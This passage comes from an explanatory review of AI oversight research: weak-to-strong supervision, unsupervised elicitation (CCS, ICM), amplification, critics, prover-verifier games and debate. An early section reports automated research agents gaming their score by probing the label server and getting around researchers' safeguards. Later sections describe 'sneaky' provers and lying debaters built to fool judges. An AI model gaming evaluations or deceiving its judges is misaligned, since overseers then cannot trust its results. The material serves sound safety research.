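The 0.97 score may be too high, because the agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test data more like practice data. Researchers therefore also tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and programming, where they could adjust settings but not change the methods themselves. The better method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about twice the programming score of the best human-tuned method. The other scored 0.75 on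 mathematics but made the student worse at programming, because it relied on the student's predictions before training, which were poor for code.

Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The gain was half a point, which was not a significant improvement. Anthropic describes this in its summary as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical post, the method had a PGR of 0.78, well below the best. The top-scoring method may therefore still be untested at that scale.

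The failed method is a clever one, and it is fairly easy to see what went wrong. It starts with the large model's own opinion, estimates how often the supervisor errs on examples of each kind, and combines the two by Bayes' rule. Say the large model thinks reply A is better with 70% probability, while the supervisor, which is right 65% of the time, prefers B. The probability that A is better is then

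0.70 × 0.35 / (0.70 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.65) = 0.56

so the method changes the label to A. If the large model's opinion had been only 52% in favour of A, the result would have been 0.37, and the label would have stayed at B. On Anthropic's production data, the large model's opinions were too weak to correct many labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they asked for those opinions too crudely, by making the model pick a letter without reasoning first.

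The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct and told the student to choose it, ignoring the supervisor. Others ran programs against tests to see which programs worked. Some changed their prediction on a single example and checked whether the PGR went up, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, but the researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents got around the researchers' attempts to prevent them.

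All of this depended on a server that held the correct labels. Anthropic chose the problem because it has a single objective score, and acknowledges that most alignment problems don't. It hopes that a sufficiently general weak-to-strong method could be used to train automated researchers to judge work that is harder to score, such as planning a research project. The evidence for this is mixed so far, because the methods tended to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents used to develop them. Anthropic has since had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of deception, sycophancy and similar failures, which also provide scores.

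### Training on consistency

One of the agents' best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used the supervisor's labels and also searched inside the student for a signal that separated true answers from false ones. The search used a technique that needs no labels, an approach researchers call *unsupervised elicitation*. A model's beliefs about a set of questions should be consistent with each other, so a developer can look for a consistent set of answers and hope that they are the true ones.

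The technique was Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Collin Burns, the first author of the weak-to-strong study, had proposed with three colleagues in 2022. It turns each question into two statements, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no", and records the model's internal activations for each. It then subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and does the same for the "no" statements, so that the word itself no longer separates the pair. Finally it trains a small probe to turn the activations into probabilities. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives the loss that the probe minimises for each pair:

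loss = (q_yes + q_no − 1)² + min(q_yes, q_no)²

Here q_yes and q_no are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two statements. The first part penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, because exactly one of the statements should be true. The second part penalises giving both statements a probability near 0.5.

| q_yes | q_no | Inconsistency | Lack of confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
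| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first and last rows have the same loss but opposite answers. CCS can sort statements into two groups, but something else has to establish which group is true. A more serious problem is that many other properties also divide the pairs neatly. A probe that detects whether a typical voter would agree with a statement could also get a loss of 0.01 on every pair.

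Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), looks for consistency among many examples at once. It searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label well from all the others. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) writes the score as

mutual predictability = sum over examples of log₂ P(this label, given all the other labels)

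The search tries different labellings to find the one with the highest score. With four examples, a labelling in which the model gives each label an 80% chance scores 4 × log₂ 0.8 = −1.3. If changing one label lowers that label's chance to 20% and the other three to 60% each, the score drops to −4.5, so the original is the better candidate.

Labelling everything "true" would defeat this procedure, since a model given only "true" labels will predict "true" again. If it gave each label a probability of 99%, the score would be almost zero, which is better than either labelling above. ICM therefore adds simple logical constraints, such as that two different answers to the same sum cannot both be correct.

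ICM works well on ordinary tasks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4 that was trained without human labels. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with the human labels Anthropic uses in production, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. People can judge those tasks, so the result doesn't show what ICM would find on tasks they can't judge. The judgments people would give on such tasks are also consistent with one another, so ICM might score them as highly as the true ones.

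### Features that stand out more than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, suspected that earlier tests had used unusually convenient data. They built datasets with three inconvenient properties that real datasets are likely to have, and tested a range of methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The methods included CCS, probes trained on an easy labelled task, and a method related to ICM that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous labels. They did not test ICM itself or any weak-to-strong method.

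First, some other feature of the data may be more salient than truth. Canavan and colleagues took grade-school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and altered one of the two, chosen at random. When the prompt included a character's agreement with the chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Adding somebody's opinion did the most damage, much as in Burns and colleagues' experiment with the supervisor's answer.

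The methods had similar trouble with real political statements. Each statement had one label for accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two were unrelated. Every method produced labels that matched leaning better than accuracy when the prompt was about leaning, but nearly every method still did so when the prompt was about accuracy. Only a combination of many probes avoided this, and it lost that advantage on a dataset of online comments. There, most methods' labels matched toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt was about explicitness.

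Second, the training data may be unbalanced. A developer looking for rare dangerous behaviour will have mostly harmless examples, and without labels cannot tell how many are harmful. This imbalance could make CCS less accurate because of the averages it subtracts. If every claim in the training data is correct, all the "yes" statements are true and all the "no" statements are false, so subtracting the two averages should remove the difference between truth and falsehood along with the difference between the words. CCS did get much worse when Canavan and colleagues trained it only on correct mathematics solutions. But it did as well as usual, or better, when they trained it only on incorrect ones, which this reasoning doesn't explain.

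They also tested the methods on logs of computer commands, some harmless and some harmful. The score here is the chance that a method ranks a random harmless log above a random harmful one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method and model | Share of harmless logs in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CCS, smaller model | 50% | 0.75 |
| Every method that trained on the logs, both models | 99% or 100% | At most 0.75 |
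| Probe trained on an easy labelled task, smaller model | Did not use the logs | 0.67 |
| Probe trained on an easy labelled task, larger model | Did not use the logs | 0.87 |

The best result came from a probe trained on correct labels for a simple task unrelated to commands. This is some evidence for easy-to-hard generalisation, though the same probe did poorly with the smaller model. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that scores were low even with balanced data, partly because the methods responded to irrelevant features such as length.

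The third difficulty is that some questions have no definite answer, or none that the model can work out. A good method should be unsure about these and confident about the rest. Canavan and colleagues mixed the mathematics solutions with political value judgements, and calculated how much of the variation in each method's scores came from the mathematics. A method that was confident only about mathematics would get close to 100%, and one that was equally confident about both would get about 50%. Every method without access to the correct labels got less than 60%, including some that were good at the mathematics. The method that relabels its own examples ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

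Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this last dataset is artificial. Mathematics and politics look so different that some methods just learned to tell them apart. The methods also failed on the political statements and command logs, which are more realistic.

They tried two remedies, each of which improved the results only sometimes. The first trained a probe on consistency and easy labelled examples together, so that the labels would rule out irrelevant features. The second combined up to 256 different probes, in case only some of them tracked the truth.

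### Failures without a warning

Canavan and colleagues could see these failures because they had the correct labels. They also used the labels to decide which of a probe's two groups counted as "true", which gave the unsupervised methods some help they would not have in practice. A developer working on D* would see only the method's own measures of success, which can look excellent even when the method has found the wrong feature. For example, a probe that assigns probabilities of 95% and 5% to the two statements in each pair has a loss of 0.0025, whether it is tracking accuracy or political leaning.

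A few reliable verdicts could expose that mistake, as in the earlier programming example, but developers turn to unsupervised elicitation mainly when they have none. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method had learned to detect something other than lawbreaking, the developer might find out only after it had missed a serious case.

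## Helping people check: smaller questions, critiques and clearer answers

A few reliable verdicts would expose many of the failures described so far, and scalable oversight is meant to provide them. Some of its methods are ordinary good practice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest choosing and training judges carefully, requiring AI agents to point out the important decisions in their work, and using structured discussion such as the Delphi method, in which experts give separate opinions and revise them over several rounds. They doubt that these practices will be enough for the hardest tasks.

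More ambitious methods change what people have to judge. A developer can split a question into smaller ones, train a model to point out flaws, or train the answering model to write more clearly. All of these rely on finding a smaller task that people can do more reliably than the original one.

### Splitting the question

Suppose a city wants to know which of two designs for a transit system is better. A developer could train a model to imitate people's opinions, but those may be poor. Training on how such systems turn out would mean waiting ten years for each new result. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, use this example to explain *iterated amplification*, which works as a loop:

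1. A person takes a question and asks a smaller one that would help, such as what each design would cost to build.
2. A copy of the current model answers it. The person then asks another, perhaps about how well each design serves people without cars, and continues for a fixed number of steps.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to give that combined answer directly, without the intermediate steps.
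5. The person starts again with copies of the improved model.

The model's first answers are random, so the person has to ignore them, and the model learns to copy the answers the person can give alone. The person then uses the model's answers to these simple questions to answer slightly harder ones, and the model learns to answer those too.

If the person always asks four smaller questions, then after one round of help the model imitates a person with four assistants. After two rounds, each assistant also has four assistants, which makes a team of 21. After ten rounds, the team has about 1.4 million members, all copies of the same person. This is the ideal case, in which the model imitates perfectly and the work divides neatly.

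Since nobody grades the final answer, the standard for a good one comes from how the person chooses the smaller questions and weighs the results, for example when deciding how much more to pay for a faster service. The model is supposed to learn these value judgements along with the facts.

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems. In one, a fixed rule shuffles 64 items, and the model must work out where an item ends up after as many as 63 shuffles. The question of where it will be after 20 shuffles can be split into two smaller ones: where it will be after 10, and where an item in that position will be after another 10. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as it did from correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation.

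Amplification also needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of splitting and combining, whereas learning the tasks directly took tens of millions of correct answers. A second model learned from those examples and then took over most of the splitting and combining.

The researchers generated these examples with a hand-written program, which replaced the person and always split the question correctly. The experiment is good evidence that the training loop can work without correct answers to the hard questions. As Christiano and colleagues say, the experiment didn't test whether people can split up a question about transit.

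Even with perfect splitting, mistakes can build up. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time about two or three shuffles, its errors are independent, and nothing else goes wrong. An answer about four to seven shuffles needs two such answers to be right, so its accuracy is 0.99², or 98%. Accuracy falls to 96% for 8 to 15 shuffles, 92% for 16 to 31, and 85% for 32 to 63. In the experiment, the combined answers at each level were also slightly less accurate than the model's answers one level below.

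### Assistants for the evaluator

People can also use trained models to help evaluate answers, rather than to produce them. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, call this *recursive reward modelling*. Their example is an AI system that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. People have already trained each assistant by rating its work on its narrower task. With the assistants' help, a person rates the novels, and those ratings train the novel-writing system. That system might then help people evaluate the results of a harder task.

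Leike and colleagues regard this as a form of iterated amplification with one important change. In the version Christiano and colleagues tested, the model imitates an answer the person and the assistants put together. Here the model only has to produce something they rate highly, so it may find an approach none of them would have thought of. This is attractive if judging a result is easier than producing one. For instance, finding a route that visits every town on a map exactly once is hard, but checking a proposed route is easy.

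The freedom to find new approaches also makes gaps in the evaluation more dangerous. Leike and colleagues warn that the breakdown has to be exhaustive, because training may push any unassessed aspect in an arbitrary direction. If no assistant checks the novels for copied passages, the novelist could learn to copy. Checklists have the same weakness. Leike and colleagues propose training one model to suggest how to divide up the evaluation and another to look for what that division leaves out, but somebody still has to judge whether the second model's list of omissions is complete.

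They also leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would accumulate. A simple model shows what this depends on:

error at this level = new error + c × error at the level below

Here c measures how strongly an assistant's mistakes affect the next system. Suppose each level adds 2 percentage points of new error. If c is 0.5, the total never exceeds 4%, however many levels there are. If c is 1.5, the total error is 2%, 5%, 9.5%, 16% and 26% at the first five levels. Leike and colleagues hope to keep such errors small by using several assistants or training some to look for the others' mistakes.

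### Raters who had not read the book

OpenAI tried a mixture of these ideas on a realistic task, summarising whole novels. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used books that averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised every passage. The same model then summarised these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book.

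People gave feedback at every level without reading the book. They first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's summaries. They judged each summary only against the text it was made from, which might be a few pages of the novel or a dozen shorter summaries. Reading an opening passage took about two and a half minutes, and comparing two summaries of it took another minute and a half. Wu and colleagues estimate that each example would have cost over 50 times as much if people had needed to read the entire book.

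For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and more than 15% got a 5. Some of the human summaries got these scores too, but on average the human summaries were much better than the model's.

A model trained only on the opening section of each book, plus one summary of that section, did about as well as models trained on every level, which suggests that skill at the lower levels carried over to the higher ones. Training on the higher levels was also difficult, and the last model trained on the full process was noticeably worse than the one before it.

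The summaries often read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* mentions that he "introduces Laura", who has cancer, without explaining who she is. It was the best-rated summary of the book from a model trained only to imitate people's summaries.

Other mistakes resulted directly from the splitting. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A rater who saw the same passage would have had little reason to object. Similarly, a detail in chapter two of a mystery novel may not seem important until chapter thirty, and resentment may build slowly through dozens of remarks that are each too minor to mention. Details missing from the first summaries cannot be recovered in later ones.

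False statements can survive for the same reason. If a passage summary wrongly reports a proposal, the next summary up may repeat it, and a rater who compares the two will find no mistake. Scores for whole books were lower than scores at any single level, which Wu and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors. They would have liked raters to check each summary against the book itself, using the lower summaries as an aid and the original text when necessary. They didn't do this because the model couldn't read enough text at once and it would have complicated the work. Even so, someone who doubted the proposal could trace it through the lower summaries to the original passage.

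### Pointing out the flaw

A critic can make a large answer easier to check without dividing it up in advance. If somebody claims that 505,579 + 900,050 = 1,505,629, a critic might object that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. The reader then only has to check 5 + 9 and whether anything carries over from the column to the right.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model could help people find flaws in summaries. They trained OpenAI models to answer questions about a passage, such as what its setting was, and to criticise the answers. Raters then looked for as many flaws in the answers as they could find, with no time limit. Half of them also saw up to eight criticisms from the model. The answers came from the model, from people doing their best, and from people who had planted a flaw that was hard to spot.

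| | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per deliberately misleading answer | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of those criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model answers in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model answers, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The people who had planted the flaws judged which criticisms were valid. The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, so raters weren't just accepting whatever the critic suggested. But most of the extra criticisms were about minor problems, usually something the answer had left out, and even with the critic's help, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws.

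The task was also fairly easy, taking people up to about ten minutes, and Saunders and colleagues warn that the benefit might not carry over to work that is really hard to judge. Their critic learned by imitating people's criticisms, so it was unlikely to raise an objection that no person would have thought of. It was also never trained to win people's approval. A critic trained that way might learn to make persuasive objections to good answers, and Saunders and colleagues accept that raters might be unable to tell these from sound objections to bad answers.

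A critic can also help only with the flaws it points out. To test whether the model detects flaws that it doesn't point out, Saunders and colleagues had it write two answers to the same question and compared two ways of choosing between them. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower estimate. In the second, the model criticised both answers, a person judged whether the criticisms were valid and how serious they were, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious flaw. If the first method picks better answers, the model is detecting flaws that its criticisms omit.

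On summaries, the first method picked better answers than the second, even though the second had a person's help. The difference was about as large for big models as for small ones. On artificial tasks, criticisms worked better than the model's own estimates for addition and for questions about school reading passages, but worse for a type of logic puzzle.

Saunders and colleagues suggest that part of this gap might arise because the model recognises the writing style of a rater whose summaries are often poor, without knowing what is wrong with a particular summary. A person might similarly say that something seems off but be unable to explain it. Either way, the critic gives the rater no specific flaw to check. Larger models did write more useful criticisms of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticise.

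In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train critic models to review computer code. They had people insert bugs into programs and describe them, so the researchers knew what a good review should find. On code where the mistakes were a model's own rather than inserted, raters preferred the critics' reviews to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time, and the critics caught more bugs. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless.

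But the critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and made fewer false reports. False reports become a bigger problem as programs improve. Suppose a critic flags 90% of faulty programs and 20% of sound ones. If half of 100 programs are faulty, it flags 45 faulty programs and 10 sound ones. If only five are faulty, it flags four or five faulty programs and 19 sound ones, so most of its warnings are false. People who learn to expect false warnings may stop reading the warnings carefully.

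The AI reviewers of mathematical proofs described earlier also found some real mistakes and missed others. A specific objection can be useful even if the reviewer is often wrong because, unlike a report that finds no mistakes, it gives a mathematician somewhere to start checking.

### Training for clearer answers

A developer can also train the model to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, and they call this property *legibility*. They found that training only for correct final answers could make the written solutions harder to follow.

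Their alternative is a game between a strong model, the prover, and a small model, the verifier. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover earns a reward for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier then trains on solutions of both kinds, which makes it harder to fool in the next round.

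The small verifier stands in for a person with limited time or ability, and the effect carried over to people. As training went on, people with little time judged the helpful solutions more accurately but the sneaky ones less accurately. Much the same process can therefore make wrong answers more convincing if the reward favours them.

The helpful prover wrote clearer solutions but got fewer problems right than a model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". A developer might accept it for a safety report but be reluctant to sell a less accurate assistant.

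The game also needs problems with known answers. Without them, a developer cannot tell which solutions should earn the helpful reward and which the sneaky one, and using raters' verdicts instead would again train the model to persuade raters. For work that people cannot check, the model would have to carry over the habit of writing clearly from mathematics or another subject with known answers.

### Are the parts easier to judge?

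The parts are clearly easier in arithmetic and in the route example. Other questions are hard to divide. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change. An answer may depend on difficult economic questions, and answering those may depend on predicting the effects of climate change. Each part is narrower than the original question but no easier to check.

Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar objection about safety assessments. They say existing methods assume that one person can judge each part of an assessment correctly. One part might be to judge how much researchers can learn about a new AI system from an experiment on a different model that they deliberately trained to misbehave. This is a much smaller question than whether the new system is safe, but it is still fuzzy, and a wrong answer could undermine any assessment that relies on the experiment.

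They answer their own objection by arguing that splitting remains useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that amplification needs only a small improvement to be useful. If ten copies of a model working together do only 10% better than one copy, the model can still learn from something better than itself, and further rounds can add to the gain.

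The more parts a task is split into, the easier each part has to be for splitting to help. Suppose a reviewer judges a whole report correctly 70% of the time, and the report splits into ten parts that must all be judged correctly for the verdict to be right. If the reviewer judges each part correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. That is worse than the 70% for judging the report whole, even though each part is far easier. At 97% per part, the chance rises to 74%, so splitting helps.

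This example is somewhat pessimistic, because a mistake about a minor part often leaves the conclusion unchanged. Splitting a question also shows reviewers where they disagree. Two experts who disagree about whether one experiment is relevant can look for evidence on that point, which is harder when they only have different impressions of a 200-page report. Bowkis and colleagues think it is still unclear whether the parts of alignment research are easy enough to judge.

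### Ten papers that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues' other objection would apply even if people judged every part perfectly. The parts of a safety assessment are mostly probabilities, and people can't combine them without knowing how they are related.

Suppose a reviewer initially thinks that a new AI system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Ten papers then test it, and it passes in all ten. All the tests rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is right, a safe system passes each test with 90% probability and an unsafe one with 30%. If the theory is wrong, safe and unsafe systems both pass each test with 90% probability. The reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong.

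An unsafe system's chance of passing any one test is therefore 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36, compared with 0.9 for a safe system. One favourable paper multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.4. A reviewer who treats the papers as independent will multiply by 0.4 once for each:

odds of unsafe, if independent = 0.4ⁿ

But the theory is right or wrong for all the papers at once, so the correct formula is

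odds of unsafe, with a shared theory = 0.9 × (1/3)ⁿ + 0.1

where n is the number of papers.

| Favourable papers | Chance of unsafe, treating papers as independent | Correct chance of unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 14% | 17% |
| 3 | 6% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9% |

The reviewer gives each paper the weight it deserves on its own, but after ten papers is still almost a thousand times too confident. If the theory is false, all ten results are worthless, and ninety more like them would not help. A study of the theory itself would be more useful. If it reduced the chance that the theory is wrong from 10% to 1%, the chance that the system is unsafe would fall to about 1%.

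This calculation was possible only because the reviewer knew about the shared theory and could quantify the doubt. Bowkis and colleagues expect some connections like this to go unnoticed, and point out that human reviewers may also share biases.

Comparing papers two at a time won't always reveal a connection between their errors either. Suppose papers A and B each independently have an even chance of being wrong, and paper C is wrong if exactly one of them is wrong and right otherwise. Knowing whether any one paper is wrong then doesn't help predict whether either of the others is. But if A and B are both right, C must be right too. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new system learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at the same time.

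One response is to rely on fewer papers. An AI agent could pick out the most important ones, but people would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent produce a small set of new studies that capture what a large collection has found. Researchers would score the set by how well another agent could use it to predict the collection's conclusions. People could read the smaller set properly, but if the whole collection relied on a false theory, a set that relied on the same theory could still score highly.

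Bayesian belief networks, which engineers use in safety cases for other technologies, might help. A Bayesian belief network is a diagram of claims, with probabilities attached to each and arrows showing which claims depend on which. It would give the right answer in the example if somebody drew an arrow from the shared theory to all ten papers. Bowkis and colleagues also want to test AI agents on sets of related events with known outcomes, to see whether the agents can work out the connections for themselves.

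## Having two models argue before a judge

Raters may be unable to tell a critic's false objections from its sound ones, so debate adds a reply to the critic, then a reply to that reply. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI models to argue against each other until they reach a point that a person can check. They hoped this would let people supervise models far more knowledgeable than themselves.

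### The game

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Two models, Alice and Bob, see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true things.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game *zero-sum*.

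Irving and colleagues give the example of two models, Alice and Bob, debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she gives up and Bob wins. The judge only has to decide whether two weeks is soon enough. Neither debater mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers, because neither expected them to change the result.

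A debater who refutes one of the opponent's points wins, even if the other points stand. This rule keeps the debate to a single line of argument, whereas competitive debaters have to answer every point. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend a flawed statement, while an honest opponent needs to expose only one flaw. Irving and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the claim, but they still treat it as something to test with real judges and questions.

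### Why a short debate can settle a long question

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 128. The correct answer is 31, but Alice says 32. The judge can add and test one number for primality, but doesn't have time to test all 128.

Bob asks Alice to split her total into the count for 1–64 and the count for 65–128. The two counts have to add up to 32, so at least one of them is false. Bob points to the false one, Alice splits that range in half, and they continue:

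| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–128 | 31 | 32 |
| 65–128 | 13 | 14 |
| 65–96 | 6 | 7 |
| 81–96 | 2 | 3 |
| 89–96 | 1 | 2 |
| 89–92 | 1 | 2 |
| 91–92 | 0 | 1 |
| 91 | 0 | 1 |

Alice has now committed to the claim that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Alice loses. If she had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false half to point to. Doubling the range adds only one split, so a debate about the first billion numbers takes about thirty splits.

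The general result comes from complexity theory, which classifies questions by the computing resources needed to answer them. A judge working alone can answer questions that it can work out quickly. With one model's help, it can also settle questions whose answers it can quickly check, such as finding a route that visits every town once. With two debaters who play perfectly, it can settle any question in a much larger class called PSPACE. These are the questions a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomically long time. Alice's claim is true when

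there is a statement by Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a further statement by Alice such that … the judge accepts.

Similarly, in Go, a full explanation of why a move is good would include every possible continuation, but one game between two perfect players is enough to show who was winning.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob has to know the true count for every range to tell which half is false. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation and still has the higher expected reward, even against an opponent with far more computing power. The result does not show that training would find the honest strategy.

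The judge also has to be right about the last point. This takes one check instead of one for every part of a divided question, but a dishonest debater can choose where the argument ends. Many people think 91 is prime because it has no obvious factors. A judge who makes only that mistake is right about 127 of the 128 numbers, yet Alice can win every debate by always putting her lie in the range that contains 91. She can exploit this error because it is systematic. If the judge's mistakes were random, she would win some debates and lose others.

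Irving and colleagues saw a hint of this in their first experiment. Two players saw a handwritten digit that the judge could not see. One player named the digit honestly and the other named a false one, then they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen six. The judge was a small neural network that recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. The honest player won 88.9% of the debates. With four pixels, the judge recognised 48.2% of digits from random pixels, and the honest player won 85.2% of the debates. Successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, probably because the players could reveal only pixels with ink in them, so an honest player could not show the judge the blank space where part of a falsely claimed 8 should have been.

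### Debates about a hidden story

The pixel game put the judge at a disadvantage by hiding the picture. Irving and colleagues had no models that reasoned better than people, so they used players who knew more than the judge. Most early language experiments did the same.

Experiments on debate usually used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly stories. The debaters could read the passage and the judge could not. Two studies in 2022 found that debates of one or two turns did not help people choose the right answer. In 2023 Michael and colleagues used skilled human debaters and longer exchanges, and judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% under *consultancy*. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong in half the cases. This is meant to resemble ordinary human feedback, where a rater hears only from the model being trained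 to get the rater's approval.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. The models could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Language-model judges reached about 76% accuracy, compared with 48% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Human judges reached 88%, compared with 60% without either. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%.

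Khan and colleagues had each model write several arguments and use the one that a judge would find most convincing. This made judges more accurate when the models were debaters, but less accurate when they were consultants. Consultants improved more when arguing for the wrong answer, because the models had already learned to argue well for correct answers and had more room to improve at defending wrong ones. The same pressure to persuade made trained models more misleading in the study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, but in debate, the presence of an equally persuasive opponent seemed to make it help judges.

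### Why hiding a text is not the same as lacking the skill

A judge who hasn't read a story can still understand it, so the judge's disadvantage is gone once a debater quotes the sentence that answers the question. But a person judging a proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics may have every page and still be unable to follow the disputed step. Quoting more of the proof won't help. The debaters would have to explain the mathematics well enough for the judge to assess the step.

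The program that marked genuine quotations also gave the judge facts to be certain of. Irving and colleagues note that debate fails if debaters can lie about what they reveal, and give the example of a debate about a coin toss in which nobody ever shows the coin. Disputes about whether an experiment supports a conclusion can rarely be settled by anything as certain as a verified quotation.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage on QuALITY shrinks when the judge can see the passage. They take this as a sign that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

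Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two situations directly in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They kept the hidden-passage task and added mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, where the judge saw the whole problem but was a weaker model than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task when they assigned the consultant a side at random. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone when the passage was hidden. On the other tasks, the results of that comparison were mixed, and stronger debaters improved the judge's accuracy less than Khan and colleagues had found.

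Consultancy is a weak baseline for judging debate, because a consultant that has to defend the wrong answer half the time will mislead some judges who would have done better alone. A developer choosing how to produce training rewards needs to know whether debate improves on a judge who just reads the answer.

### When the judge can see everything

Elasky and colleagues used a fairer baseline and did not assign the models answers to defend. One model, the proposer, wrote its own solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. In debates, a critic model also gave its reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

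They scored judges by *macro-F1*, the average of how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 70% of the solutions were correct, a judge that approved everything would be 70% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 41%.

| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points |
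| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 |

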